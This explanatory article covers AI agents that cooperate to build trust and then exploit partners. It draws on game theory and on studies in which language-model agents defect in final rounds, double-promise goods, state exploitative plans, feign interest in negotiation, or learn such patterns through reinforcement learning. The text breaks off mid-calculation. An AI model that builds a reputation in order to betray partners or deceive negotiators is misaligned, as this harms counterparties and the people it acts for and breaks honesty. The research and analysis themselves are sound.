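# AI agents that cooperate first and exploit later

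## What counts as cooperating in order to exploit later?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions as results come in. Most current agents run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and people have begun to let them deal with one another. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week trial in December 2025, agents running on the company's Claude models haggled on behalf of its employees and struck 186 deals over real belongings, including a snowboard. Agents that trade or share work have to rely on each other to some extent, which allows one to cheat by cooperating with another in order to gain at its expense later.

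For example, one trading agent sells printer parts to another, which buys them for a repair firm and pays in advance. Over two months the seller fills twenty orders of about $40 each, on time and as described. The buyer then prepays $5,000 for a bulk order, which it would not have done with an unfamiliar seller. The seller keeps the money and ships nothing.

Human traders were cooperating first and exploiting later long before language models traded anything. *Bazaar* (Post, Shah and Mislove) uses feedback histories from eBay's British site to describe one seller who made more from two fraudulent sales of expensive goods than from hundreds of honest sales. If a rating system counts every sale equally, a seller can build a reputation on small sales and then cheat on large ones, a weakness that *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) calls "value imbalance". Kerr and Cohen simulated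 a market of 250 sellers who did this and 250 honest ones under five published systems for rating traders. Under four of them, the cheats earned between 26% and 125% more than honest sellers. Under the fifth, which scales each change in a seller's standing to the value of the sale, they earned about a third of an honest seller's profit.

### The game and its terms

The prisoner's dilemma reduces such a case to its incentives. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. A player who defects against a cooperating partner gains at that partner's expense. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard payoffs, shown below, to test how language models play.

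| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | player 3, partner 3 | player 0, partner 5 |
| **Player defects** | player 5, partner 0 | player 1, partner 1 |

In a single round, a player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each instead of 1.

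When a game is repeated, a player can retaliate in later rounds against a partner who defects. This threat is a stronger deterrent when another round is more likely and when the partner has a higher discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. If future payoffs matter enough to the players, cooperation can be an equilibrium. But if both players know which round is the last, neither can retaliate against a defection in that round. A player who foresees this has a reason to defect one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

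Unlike in the table, the buyer in the printer-parts case moves first, by paying. The stakes also grow from $40 to $5,000, whereas the basic dilemma repeats the same payoffs every time.

Agents can also send messages that are free to send and don't bind them, which game theorists call cheap talk. An example is the seller writing that the bulk order will ship on Friday. A commitment, by contrast, prevents or penalizes later defection, as when a third party holds the $5,000 until the goods arrive.

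*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines deception in a way that works for programs as well as people. An agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold. Under this definition, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition of deception with a worked example.

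One example is a small war game. A signaller has a hidden type (in game theory, a private trait of a player that others know only as probabilities). It is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise. The signaller defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this choice then decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets a payoff of 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller that defends therefore gives up a payoff of 1 to gain 2. The opponent holds back as it would against a strong signaller, so it has a false belief. The weak signaller caused that belief to avoid an attack, so it has deceived the opponent through its actions alone.

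The opponent in this game knows that one signaller in ten is weak, and it still counts as deceived. By the same reasoning, a buyer that prepays knowing there is some risk of fraud is deceived if it is defrauded. Some readers will find this use of "deceived" too broad. Philosophers also disagree about the "false belief" part. A survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists among the disputed questions whether deceiving someone must aim at causing a false belief or whether keeping them from a true one is enough.

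### Three conditions

An agent follows an exploitative plan when its early cooperative steps benefit the partner, or appear to, and increase what the partner has at stake, and the agent takes them partly to increase that stake. These early steps are the preparatory stage. The later move, by which the agent takes its gain, is the exploitative step.

These plans differ from plain fraud in that their early steps benefit the other party, or appear to. Kerr and Cohen also simulated sellers with no preparatory stage, which opened an account, cheated from the first sale and then moved on to a new account. These sellers did better than the value-imbalance sellers under all five rating systems, so a cheat has little need to cooperate first in a market that readily trusts newcomers. The words "or appear to" cover early steps that only look good. For example, a seller may list a phone as "like new"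 but send one in "good" condition, and the buyer may still be pleased and ready to spend more.

The exposure condition compares what the partner risks with what it would have risked without the early steps. In a market, the agent's reputation increases that risk. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation depends on how good its ratings are and how long a record supports them. Better ratings or a longer record bring in more business, and so more value that the agent could steal. In a prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs, the stakes never grow, but early cooperation can still expose a partner that would have stopped cooperating after a defection. The partner keeps cooperating, so the agent can still defect and leave it with a payoff of 0.

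Every reliable supplier meets both of these conditions, because good service earns larger orders, and larger orders give the customer more to lose. An honest supplier differs only in purpose from one that plans to exploit the customer later, and purpose is the condition that outsiders find hardest to check.

The word "partly" is needed because the printer-parts seller presumably also wanted its margin on each small order. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) allows for such mixed motives. In one example, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, wants to look good to her friends and wants the tax deduction, and none of these reasons would have been enough alone. She intends all three outcomes, but not the charity newsletter she also starts to receive. Under the paper's definition, an agent also intends the steps it takes as means to an end. So a seller can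 want both the $10 margin and the future prepayment, and its deliveries are still part of an exploitative plan.

The agent that Gatta and colleagues describe is harder to classify. At every moment it chooses between honest service and a single profitable betrayal, and it may never set a date for the betrayal. But if it looks ahead, the option to betray later is part of what makes a good reputation worth building, and so is one of its reasons for serving well. Under the purpose condition, its plan is already exploitative, even if the betrayal never becomes worthwhile.

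A fixed script that cooperates first and defects later does not count, because any purpose behind the switch belongs to the person who wrote it. *In Trust We Survive* (2026) pits a learning agent against programmed opponents, including one that cooperates for an initial phase and then defects, much as a planner might. Sahbane and colleagues reserve the word "agent" for systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently, and a script that switches at a preset point would not.

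Deception is deliberately not one of the conditions. Most exploitative plans involve it, because the partner would not make itself vulnerable if it knew the plan. But a supplier could openly warn a repair firm that it will triple its price once the firm has refitted its workshop around the supplier's parts, and the firm could accept because the early discount is worth having. The supplier would deceive nobody, but it would still be creating a dependence in order to profit from it later.

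### Four look-alikes

In the printer-parts case, the seller filled twenty orders, then took one prepayment and delivered no goods for it. A plan to exploit the buyer would produce this record, but so would at least four other sequences of events.

The seller may have made its earlier deliveries only for the profit on them, and decided to keep the $5,000 only when it arrived. This is opportunistic defection. The deliveries raised the buyer's exposure, but that was not one of the seller's reasons for making them. It is hard to tell from an agent's moves alone whether it planned to defect, as ten-round games run by Pal and colleagues show. When they told five models that the game would last exactly ten rounds, four cooperated throughout. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5, cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in every game it played. It may have planned this from the first round, or it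 may have realized only in the tenth that the other player could no longer respond.

A change of mind requires an earlier intention to deliver. Suppose the seller meant to fill the bulk order, found that its own supplier had doubled its price, and dropped the job without refunding the buyer. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) detect something close to this in *When Agents Lie*. In each round of their games, an agent writes a private plan, makes a public announcement and then acts. They call a deviation impulsive if the plan matched the announcement but the action did not, and premeditated if the agent had already planned to break the announcement. The plan covers only one round, though, so a premeditated deviation need not be the last step of a scheme that began several rounds before. Their classification also includes an agent that plans to break its word but then keeps it, which leaves the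 same public record as an honest trader.

Retaliation is a response to a real or supposed wrong by the partner. It is common among language models. In Pal and colleagues' first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o never cooperated after a round in which the other player exploited them, and Llama 3.3 did so in only 13 of 50 trials. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a game in which each agent picks a number and a higher pick reduces the other's profit. In this game, a pick of about 5 could be either a punishment or a way to gain at the end. When the experimenters made one agent's opponent jump to 5.625 in round six, the agent answered with 5.0, then returned to 3.75 once the opponent backed down. An agent in the same study went up to 4.5 as the game neared its end and then, in the last round, to 5.25, its most profitable reply.

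Retaliation is the easiest of the four to recognise when the record is complete, because the provocation comes first. But records are often incomplete. In Wang, Shi and colleagues' *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market run by language-model agents, the platform logs a sale as completed once both sides confirm it, even if the buyer did not receive what the seller promised. If a partner cheats an agent in such a sale and the agent retaliates in the next one, the agent appears in the log as the first to defect.

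Finally, the seller may have made a mistake, such as losing the order or promising the same stock to someone else. All five models that Wang and colleagues tested under ordinary instructions tried at some point to promise one item to several buyers. The platform does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so an agent that loses track of its stock can do this as easily as one that is playing its buyers against each other. Even with no instruction to cheat, 15.4% of agreed sales went through with a missing or overstated item. That share rose to 33.4% when the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders. Honest human sellers get complaints too. The typical eBay seller in Post and colleagues' records has over 99% positive feedback but still a few negative entries, of the kind that follow a lost parcel or a misunderstanding.

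So a run of cooperative moves followed by a defection fits all five histories. A longer record helps somewhat to tell them apart, because honest mistakes should happen on cheap and expensive orders alike. A seller who fails only on expensive orders is probably not just careless. But opportunists also prefer expensive orders, so this pattern doesn't show whether the seller planned the defection.

Researchers can also ask agents what they plan to do. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) questioned GPT-4o sellers before they acted in a simulated market. They classed all the sellers as planning to exploit the market's closing rounds, and about 23% as planning the small-sales-then-large-sales trick. These are stated intentions, and asking about the end of the game may itself suggest exploiting it. Shi and colleagues similarly caution that the private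 plans in their study are model-generated text and may not reflect the process that produced the action.

### Who shares an intention with whom

During the twenty deliveries, the seller and the buyer agreed on prices and dates, and each wanted all of those sales to go through. But the seller's hidden purpose makes it unclear whether they intended the trade together or each merely pursued its own end in a way that suited the other. Philosophers call it "shared intention" when several agents intend one activity together, and they dispute what it requires.

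When several agents exploit someone else, there is also the question of whether they share a plan or have separate goals that happen to fit together for a time. Post and colleagues describe eBay users who gave each other good feedback for sales that never took place, in order to look trustworthy to real buyers. They also cite one user who ran 260 accounts and took more than $717,000 from over 5,000 people. That user planned the scheme alone, so there was no one to share an intention with. The question would arise if 260 separate AI agents, each with its own goal, had done the same.

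Answering one question does not answer the other. Two sellers may fully share a plan to defraud a buyer while sharing nothing with the buyer. One seller may also be cooperating with the other only until the money arrives, in which case both questions apply to the two sellers.

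## When does it pay to cooperate first and defect later?

An agent that cheats a partner gives up whatever it would have earned later by dealing honestly with that partner. An exploitative plan is therefore profitable when its one large gain exceeds those lost earnings. We can calculate both in a small trading example.

A seller and a buyer trade once per round. If the seller is honest, it earns a profit equal to that round's stake. If it cheats, it gets three times the stake, but the buyer finds out and never trades with it again. The seller's discount factor δ is 0.9.

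### One large trade among small ones

If every round has a stake of 1, honest trading is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Cheating brings in 3 once, so the seller does better by staying honest. Any seller whose δ is at least 2/3 earns at least as much from honesty as from cheating, because 1/(1 − δ) is then at least 3.

Now suppose the stake is 20 in round 10 and 1 in every other round. The table shows how much each course of action is worth to the seller, counting from the round in which it decides.

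| Deciding in | Stay honest for good | Cheat now | Cheat in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1** | 17.4 | 3 | 29.4 |
| **Round 9** | 27.1 | 3 | 55 |
| **Round 10** | 29 | 60 | 60 |

In round 10, the seller gets 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 29 by delivering, counting all later trades, and 60 by cheating. In round 9, it gets 3 by cheating immediately, or 1 + 0.9 × 60 = 55 by delivering and then cheating in round 10. So it trades honestly nine times and then cheats. The seller's patience, which kept it honest for good when the stake was constant, now leads it to wait for the large trade before cheating.

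The plan suits sellers with δ between about 0.59 and about 0.976. A less patient seller would take the 3 in round 1. A more patient one would stay honest even in round 10, because its later trades are worth more to it than the extra 40 from cheating.

The seller has reason to cheat when a trade is large compared with the business that follows it. With δ at 0.9 and later stakes of 1, the later trades are worth 9. Cheating brings an extra profit of twice the current stake, so the seller prefers to cheat when the stake is above 4.5. A high stake doesn't tempt the seller if it lasts. If the stake rose to 20 in round 10 and stayed there, honest trading would be worth 200 from then on, against 60 for cheating.

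A buyer who knew all this could make the same calculation and would refuse the trade of 20. It could keep trading at a stake of 1, where the seller has no reason to cheat. The refusal also hurts the seller, whose business is now worth 10 instead of the 17.4 it would have earned by trading honestly, including on the large order. The seller would gladly post a deposit or split the order to persuade the buyer. If it can do neither, the plan works only on a buyer who is unsure of something.

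The buyer may be unsure of the seller's type. Suppose the buyer gains the stake from an honest trade, loses the same amount if cheated, and thinks there is a 60% chance that this seller never cheats. Then the large trade has an expected value of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 = 4, so the buyer accepts. The nine honest rounds haven't changed the 60%, because both types of seller would have delivered in all of them.

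Or the buyer may be unsure about the stakes. It may know that the seller would cheat for 60 but not realize that round 10 offers that much. For example, a routine order for printer parts might come with a login to the repair firm's customer records, which are worth far more to the seller than the order.

### When both sides know the last round

The trades in this example have no last round. Suppose instead that there are exactly twenty, each with a stake of 1, and that both sides know it. As in a prisoner's dilemma of known length, the seller would cheat in the last round, so the buyer refuses that trade. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, then rules out each earlier trade. The two never trade, though both would have gained from twenty honest trades.

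Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, start from the same result for the prisoner's dilemma. They find it disturbing, because in a large number of experiments people did cooperate for at least part of such games. They then change one assumption. One player, Column, thinks there is a small chance, ε, that the other player, Row, can only play tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Row is in fact selfish and free to play as it likes. The argument that it will nonetheless cooperate for most of a long game goes as follows:

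1. If Row ever makes a move that a tit-for-tat player would not make, both players know that Row is selfish. Backward induction then applies to the rest of the game, and both defect until the end.
2. While Row's type is still in doubt, Column has a safe strategy, which is to cooperate until Row defects and to defect from then on. If Row does play tit-for-tat, this earns Column the full reward of cooperation in every remaining round. If Row is selfish, it costs Column at most one bad round. So Column can expect at least ε times the full reward, less that one round.
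3. Row can get almost as much as Column by playing tit-for-tat itself, because a tit-for-tat player never falls more than one exploited round behind its opponent.
4. Row therefore gains a fixed amount by defecting early, but loses an amount that grows with the number of rounds left. If enough rounds remain, it imitates tit-for-tat with certainty.

With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Row imitates tit-for-tat as long as more than 6/ε + 2 rounds remain, where ε is the probability Column gives to Row being a tit-for-tat player. If ε is 10%, the threshold is 62 rounds, whether the whole game has 100 rounds or 10,000. This threshold is an upper limit, and Kreps and colleagues point out that their limits are loose. The formula applies to a ten-round game only if ε is above 75%. In the ten-round games of Pal and colleagues, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and then defected. This looks like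 Row's strategy and contradicts strict backward induction, but the proof does not explain it.

Row must also imitate a cooperator that retaliates. If Column thought Row might cooperate unconditionally, it would defect in every round. Kreps and colleagues also consider a player who enjoys cooperating with someone who cooperates back. If only one player is unsure whether the other is like this, both still defect in every round. If both are unsure, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but there is also an equilibrium in which they never cooperate.

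Cooperation can arise even when Column isn't fooled. In one variant, Column knows that Row is selfish, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column acts as if deceived because it also profits from the cooperation. Each plans to exploit the other by defecting near the end, but these plans make both better off for most of the game.

Doubt about when the game ends has a similar effect. A fact is common knowledge when both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible when the number of rounds is very slightly short of common knowledge. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues in the laboratory and judged it a good predictor of how people play.

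If the stakes stay the same in every round, the partner may lose nothing overall, even after the defection. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through a five-round case adapted from *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982). A board fills the same post five times. A safe candidate is always worth 0.5 to the board. An abler candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's preferred policy and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a 1/3 chance that he shares its preference. If he doesn't, he gets 3 in the post by following his own policy and 2 by following the board's. Out of the post, he gets 1 by following his own.

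In equilibrium, the board appoints the abler candidate in the first four rounds. If he disagrees with the board, he still follows its policy for three rounds, then tosses a coin to choose between its policy and his own in the fourth, and follows his own in the last. He earns 10 on average, compared with 7 if he had shown his preference at once. The board earns about 3.9 on average against such a candidate, which is more than the 2.5 it would have earned by appointing the safe candidate in all five rounds. The buyer in the trading example does much worse, gaining 1 in each of nine rounds and then losing 20, for a net loss of 11.

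### An enemy that tells the truth

When the stakes are the same in every round, a selfish player defects late because the game is about to end. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studies players who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain, and describes when that person would gain by exploiting a reputation. In his main model, an adviser knows something that a listener needs to know, and the stakes in each period are random. The adviser is either a friend, who tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the listener to get it wrong.

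A simple example shows how the enemy reasons. Suppose a firm faces two yes-or-no questions in turn, and "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right. The firm thinks its adviser is a friend with probability 2/3. It answers each question with a number between 0 (certainly no) and 1 (certainly yes), for instance by dividing its money between two products. Its loss is the squared distance between its answer and the right one, multiplied by the question's importance, which is 1 for the first question and 6 for the second. An enemy gains what the firm loses. After each question, the firm learns the right answer and therefore whether the adviser lied.

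The calculation starts from the end:

1. On the second question, the enemy has no reputation left to protect, so it lies. The firm allows for this, and on hearing "yes" it answers 2/3. If the right answer was "no", the firm loses 6 × (2/3)², or about 2.67, and the enemy gains that amount.
2. If the enemy has already lied on the first question, the firm ignores its advice on the second and answers 1/2. The enemy then gains only 6 × (1/2)², or 1.5.
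3. On the first question, a lie to a firm that fully believes it would gain the enemy 1, followed by 1.5, which makes 2.5. The truth gains it nothing now and 2.67 later. So the enemy tells the truth, and the firm is right to believe it.

If the second question had importance 5 instead, the enemy would get 2.25 by lying on the first and 2.22 by telling the truth, so it would lie on the first at least some of the time. The better the enemy's reputation, the less important the second question has to be for the enemy to tell the truth on the first. When the firm is 90% sure that its adviser is not an enemy, an enemy tells the truth on the first question if the second is at least about 1.8 times as important. When the firm is only two-thirds sure, the second must be more than five times as important.

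Chance sets the stakes in Sobel's model, so the enemy cannot choose in advance when to lie and must wait for a question that is important enough. The seller in the trading example must also wait if each round has a 1-in-20 chance of a stake of 20 and otherwise a stake of 1. If the buyer accepts every trade, delivering on small orders and cheating on the first large one is worth 27.2 to the seller, while honesty throughout is worth 19.5. The agent that Gatta and colleagues describe is in a similar position, since it may never set a date for its betrayal.

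Salonen and Wiberg sum up Sobel's result by saying that partnerships last "until someone cashes in". Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who apply this kind of reasoning to spies and their sources, also note that in equilibrium trust-building typically comes before exploitation. But Sobel also concludes that people can sustain long relationships without binding contracts, even with partners they don't fully trust, because an enemy has to give useful information or perform useful services to become credible.

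Sobel assumes that a friend always tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, drops this assumption and finds that suspicion can keep even honest advisers from saying what they believe. In his model, a bad adviser always wants the listener to lean one way, say towards a risky investment. Recommending that investment then damages an adviser's reputation even if the recommendation turns out to be right. A good adviser who wants the listener to trust her on later questions may therefore advise against the investment even when she believes in it. If she cares enough about those later questions, her advice on the first one conveys no information. So when a partner is wary of exploitative plans, honest agents bear some of the resulting harm.

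### Raising the stakes slowly

Sobel's listener cannot choose how much is at stake, but a buyer usually can, and can start with small orders. Sobel also has a model of this kind, in which one player lends money and the other either invests it or defaults. Hua and Watson (2022) report in *Starting small in project choice* that the loans grow gradually in equilibrium. In Watson's (1999) *Starting Small and Commitment*, two partners who are unsure of each other jointly set the stakes of their relationship. In the most efficient equilibria, they generally start small and build up, and the good and bad types separate quickly. Two good partners can reach lasting cooperation however pessimistic they were about each other at the start.

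Hua and Watson examine a one-sided version that closely matches the trading example. In each period a principal chooses the stake, and an agent either cooperates, earning the stake, or betrays, earning *x* times the stake and ending the game. Only the agent knows its *x*. When δ is 0.9, cooperating forever at a constant stake is worth ten times the stake, so an agent whose *x* is 10 or less, which Hua and Watson call a good type, can cooperate indefinitely. An agent with a higher *x* is a bad type and will eventually betray.

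The principal would like bad types to betray while the stakes are low, but a bad type prefers to wait if the stakes are about to rise sharply. For example, at a stake of 1, a seller with an *x* of 20 can betray now for 20, or it can deliver, earn 1, and betray in the next round for 18 (0.9 × 20) times the new stake. Waiting is better if the new stake is above about 1.056. A buyer who raises the stake by 5% a round gives this seller no reason to wait, but the buyer needs 62 rounds to raise the stake from 1 to 20.

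The schedule can be worth the delay, even when the buyer will probably be cheated. Suppose the buyer thinks that nine sellers in ten have an *x* of 20 and the tenth is a good type. As before, the buyer gains the stake from each honest trade, loses it when cheated, and discounts the future at the same rate as the seller. A relationship with a good type on this schedule is worth about 18 to the buyer. Its expected gain from meeting a good type is therefore 0.1 × 18, or 1.8, which is more than its expected loss from betrayal in the first round, 0.9 × 1, or 0.9.

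Less greedy bad sellers are harder to catch. A seller with an *x* of 12 prefers to wait whenever the next stake is more than about 1.9% higher. On the 5% schedule, it would deliver for about sixty rounds and betray only once the stake stopped rising at 20. The buyer would discover the greediest sellers first and the more patient ones last, when it had the most to lose. With δ at 0.9, even the greediest seller would wait if the next stake were more than 11% higher. The printer-parts buyer in the earlier case gave sellers far more reason to wait than that by raising the stake from $40 to $5,000 in a single step.

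The buyer must also resist changing the schedule. If every seller with an *x* of 20 betrays in the first round, a seller that delivers must be a good type, and the buyer will want to raise the stake to 20 at once. A bad type that foresees this will also deliver in the first round. Hua and Watson therefore look for equilibria that the principal, here the buyer, would not want to revise later. The stakes in these equilibria still start small and rise gradually to their maximum, and cooperation remains possible whatever the mix of types. Hua and Watson also cite some evidence that people behave like this. In an experiment by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, players who could choose the stakes of a two-round prisoner's dilemma started small to achieve cooperation.

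Starting small does not protect a buyer from the seller in the main example, which is a good type with an *x* of only 3. This seller would stay honest at a steady stake of 1 or 20, or while the stake rose slowly from one to the other. It cheats only because a single trade outweighs all the business that follows. A buyer could screen it for a hundred rounds, find nothing wrong, and still be cheated on the one exceptionally large order.

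### Which assumptions fail for AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply these models to AI. *The Confidence Game* (2026) uses them to study people who delegate tasks to an AI agent without being sure of its type. But several of the models' assumptions are doubtful for AI agents, starting with the assumption that each agent has a lasting identity.

In the trading example with a constant stake of 1, a seller that cheats loses later trades worth 9 to it. If it could open a new account and find another buyer straight away, it could cheat in every round and earn 30. The sellers that Kerr and Cohen simulated did so well because they cheated from the first sale and moved on. Hua and Watson describe a model by Ghosh and Ray that deals with this problem. In that model, nobody can see a newcomer's past, and partners keep cooperation low at the start of every new relationship, which makes cheating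 and moving on less profitable. In the trading example, it would take three rounds without profit at the start of each new relationship to make honesty the better choice.

The assumption is also less safe for software, because an account can keep its name while the agent behind it changes. An operator might replace the underlying model between rounds 9 and 10, or just edit its instructions. The nine honest rounds would then be weak evidence of how the agent will behave in the tenth. On the other hand, many copies of the same model may be trading at once. If buyers know this, one copy's cheating could make all of them lose business, a larger loss than a single human seller would face. It's not obvious which effect is larger.

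The models also assume that the players know the payoffs, or at least the odds of each type. Hua and Watson assume that both players know the distribution from which the agent's *x* is drawn. The buyer in the trading example can work out that 4.5 is the highest safe stake only because it knows that δ is 0.9 and that cheating triples the profit. A language-model agent has no stated discount factor. Its goals depend on its training and on instructions that its partner usually can't read, and the agent itself may misjudge the results of a betrayal.

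If developers make most agents honest, partners will reasonably trust agents more, and a dishonest agent will gain more by imitating an honest one. The enemy adviser gains 2.67 on the second question when the firm is 2/3 sure that the adviser is honest, and 4.86 when the firm is 90% sure.

Whether it pays to cooperate first also depends on how often cheating is detected. In the trading example the buyer always notices when it is cheated, and in Morris's model the truth comes out after every decision. Records can be less reliable than that. In the simulated market of Wang and colleagues, the platform logged sales as completed even if the buyer had not received what the seller promised. If the buyer in the trading example notices less than 22% of the times it is cheated, and the stake stays constant at 1, the seller does better to cheat in every round, with no preparatory stage.

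Finally, the players in these models always choose the best move given their beliefs about the other players, but language models often don't. In Pal and colleagues' ten-round games, most of the language models didn't defect in the last round, when it was safe to do so.

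## How do AI agents learn such behaviour?

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, gets a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices it made in attempts that scored well. When one score covers a whole series of dealings with a partner, an agent can learn to cooperate with the partner first and exploit it later, even though nobody told it to deceive anyone.

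### One score for the whole series

Take the seller from the trading example and cut its business down to two orders. The first is small and brings a profit of 1 if the seller delivers and 3 if it cheats. If it delivers, the buyer places a large order, which brings 20 for delivering and 60 for cheating. A cheated buyer orders nothing more. An untrained seller chooses at random, with these results:

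| What the seller does | Share of attempts | Total profit | Difference from the average of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheats on the small order** | 50% | 3 | −19 |
| **Delivers both orders** | 25% | 21 | −1 |
| **Delivers the small order, cheats on the large one** | 25% | 61 | +39 |

REINFORCE, a long-established training rule, makes every choice in an attempt more likely if the attempt scored above average and less likely if it scored below. The seller delivers the small order in the attempts at −1 and +39, which average +19, so it learns to deliver that order. It cheats on the large order only in the attempt at +39, so it learns to do that too.

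If the developer scored each order separately, the seller would learn to cheat on the small order straight away, because cheating earns 3 instead of 1. Scoring the whole series makes the seller honest at first. It would also make the seller honest on the large order if delivering that order led to further business worth more than 40.

A seller would rarely discover by chance that it can profit by delivering twenty small orders and then cheating on a large one. If it chose at random whether to deliver each order, it would deliver all twenty about once in a million attempts. A seller that already delivers 95% of the time would do so in 36% of attempts. Language models start reinforcement learning with habits they picked up from human text. If those habits are mostly honest, the models can more easily learn to cheat after long good service, because they more often reach the point where cheating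 is profitable.

The trained seller may be acting out of habit rather than following a plan. One test is to tell it that no large order will follow. If it was delivering small orders to get the large one, it should now cheat on the small ones.

### A negotiator that feigned interest

Negotiation agents learned a small deception from this kind of training in *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017). The agents were neural networks that exchanged written messages with a partner to divide books, hats and balls. Each side had its own values for the items, which totalled 10 points, and could not see the other's.

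In one dialogue, only the two hats had any value to the agent, at 5 points each. It first offered the human the ball in return for everything else, including four books worthless to the agent. When the human refused, the agent said it needed the hats and the human could have the rest. The human agreed, and the agent scored 10 to the human's 6. Lewis and colleagues found "numerous" cases like this, in which an agent showed interest in a worthless item and later gave it up as a compromise.

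They built the agent in three stages:

1. A network learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily.
2. The network then negotiated with a fixed copy of itself, and REINFORCE adjusted its words according to its final score. Later words got more of the credit, by a factor of 0.95 per word. In a dialogue of typical length, about 50 words, the first word got roughly 8% as much credit as the last. After every four of these updates, the researchers made one further imitation update to keep the language human.
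3. When its turn came, the agent drafted ten possible messages, simulated five endings for each, and sent the one with the best average score.

The agent in the hats dialogue used all three stages. The human dialogues were generally honest, so the imitation network assigned a low probability to deceptive messages. The later stages favoured whatever scored well. Imitation may still have contributed to the deception, because the people in those dialogues earned a bonus for top scores and some may have bluffed.

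The paper doesn't count the feints or test whether they raised scores, and the human might have accepted the same split without a feint. The feint also lacks a preparatory stage, because the agent opened with a demand and its fake concession did not increase what the human could lose.

Another misleading habit was also closely fitted to the training partner. The agents often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human dialogues, messages that began this way usually came at the end, so the simulated partner rarely kept bargaining after one. Human partners found the habit frustrating. The full agent beat the imitation network by 8.3 points to 4.2, but beat people by only 4.6 to 4.2. People reached a deal with the full agent in 57% of dialogues, compared with 77% with the imitation network.

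### Shaping a partner that learns

The partner in that training never changed. If a partner keeps learning, an agent can gain by influencing what it learns. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described a simple way to do this in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies that Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*. They proved that one player can use a strategy that fixes the ratio between the two players' gains over mutual defection, whatever the other does, and they called such strategies extortionate. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection earns each player 1, and the following strategy gains three times as much above that as its partner does.

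| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 11/13 |
| **Only the partner defected** | 1/2 |
| **Only the extortioner defected** | 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 0 |

This works because the extortioner ties changes in its chance of cooperating to both players' gains. Each change is its chance of cooperating next, minus 1 if it has just cooperated or 0 if it has just defected. This always equals its own gain minus three times its partner's, all divided by 26. After mutual cooperation, for example, both gain 2 and the extortioner's chance of cooperating next is 11/13, so the change is 11/13 − 1 = −2/13, which equals (2 − 6)/26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates cannot keep rising or falling. Its gain therefore averages three times its partner's.

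If the partner always cooperates, it receives an average payoff of about 1.91, while the extortioner receives 3.73. If the partner always defects, both end up with 1. A partner that learns by making small improvements to its own payoff therefore moves towards full cooperation, and most of the benefit goes to the extortioner. Press and Dyson point out that a partner who understands the strategy can hold out for a better split. The extortioner defects now and then throughout the game rather than exploiting its partner in a single step.

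In opponent shaping, the agent works out how its behaviour will change its partner's next learning step. Jakob Foerster and colleagues published an influential method in 2018 under the name LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. Let x describe the agent's behaviour and y the partner's, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. The partner learns by changing y by η × ∂V₂/∂y, where η is its learning rate. The agent, with learning rate δ, changes x by

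Δx = δ × [∂V₁/∂x + η × (∂V₁/∂y) × (∂²V₂/∂x∂y)]

An ordinary learner uses only the first term, which measures how x affects its payoff if the partner stays the same. The second term measures how x changes the partner's learning and how that change affects the agent's payoff.

Suppose that a partner makes y thousand units of a product a day, at a cost of 50 cents each. The agent sells them for $1 each and pays the partner x dollars per unit. Then V₁ = (1 − x)y and V₂ = (x − 0.5)y. Pay starts at 60 cents, output at 100 units, and both learning rates are 0.5. One update goes as follows:

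1. The partner earns 10 cents a unit, so it raises output by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 50 units.
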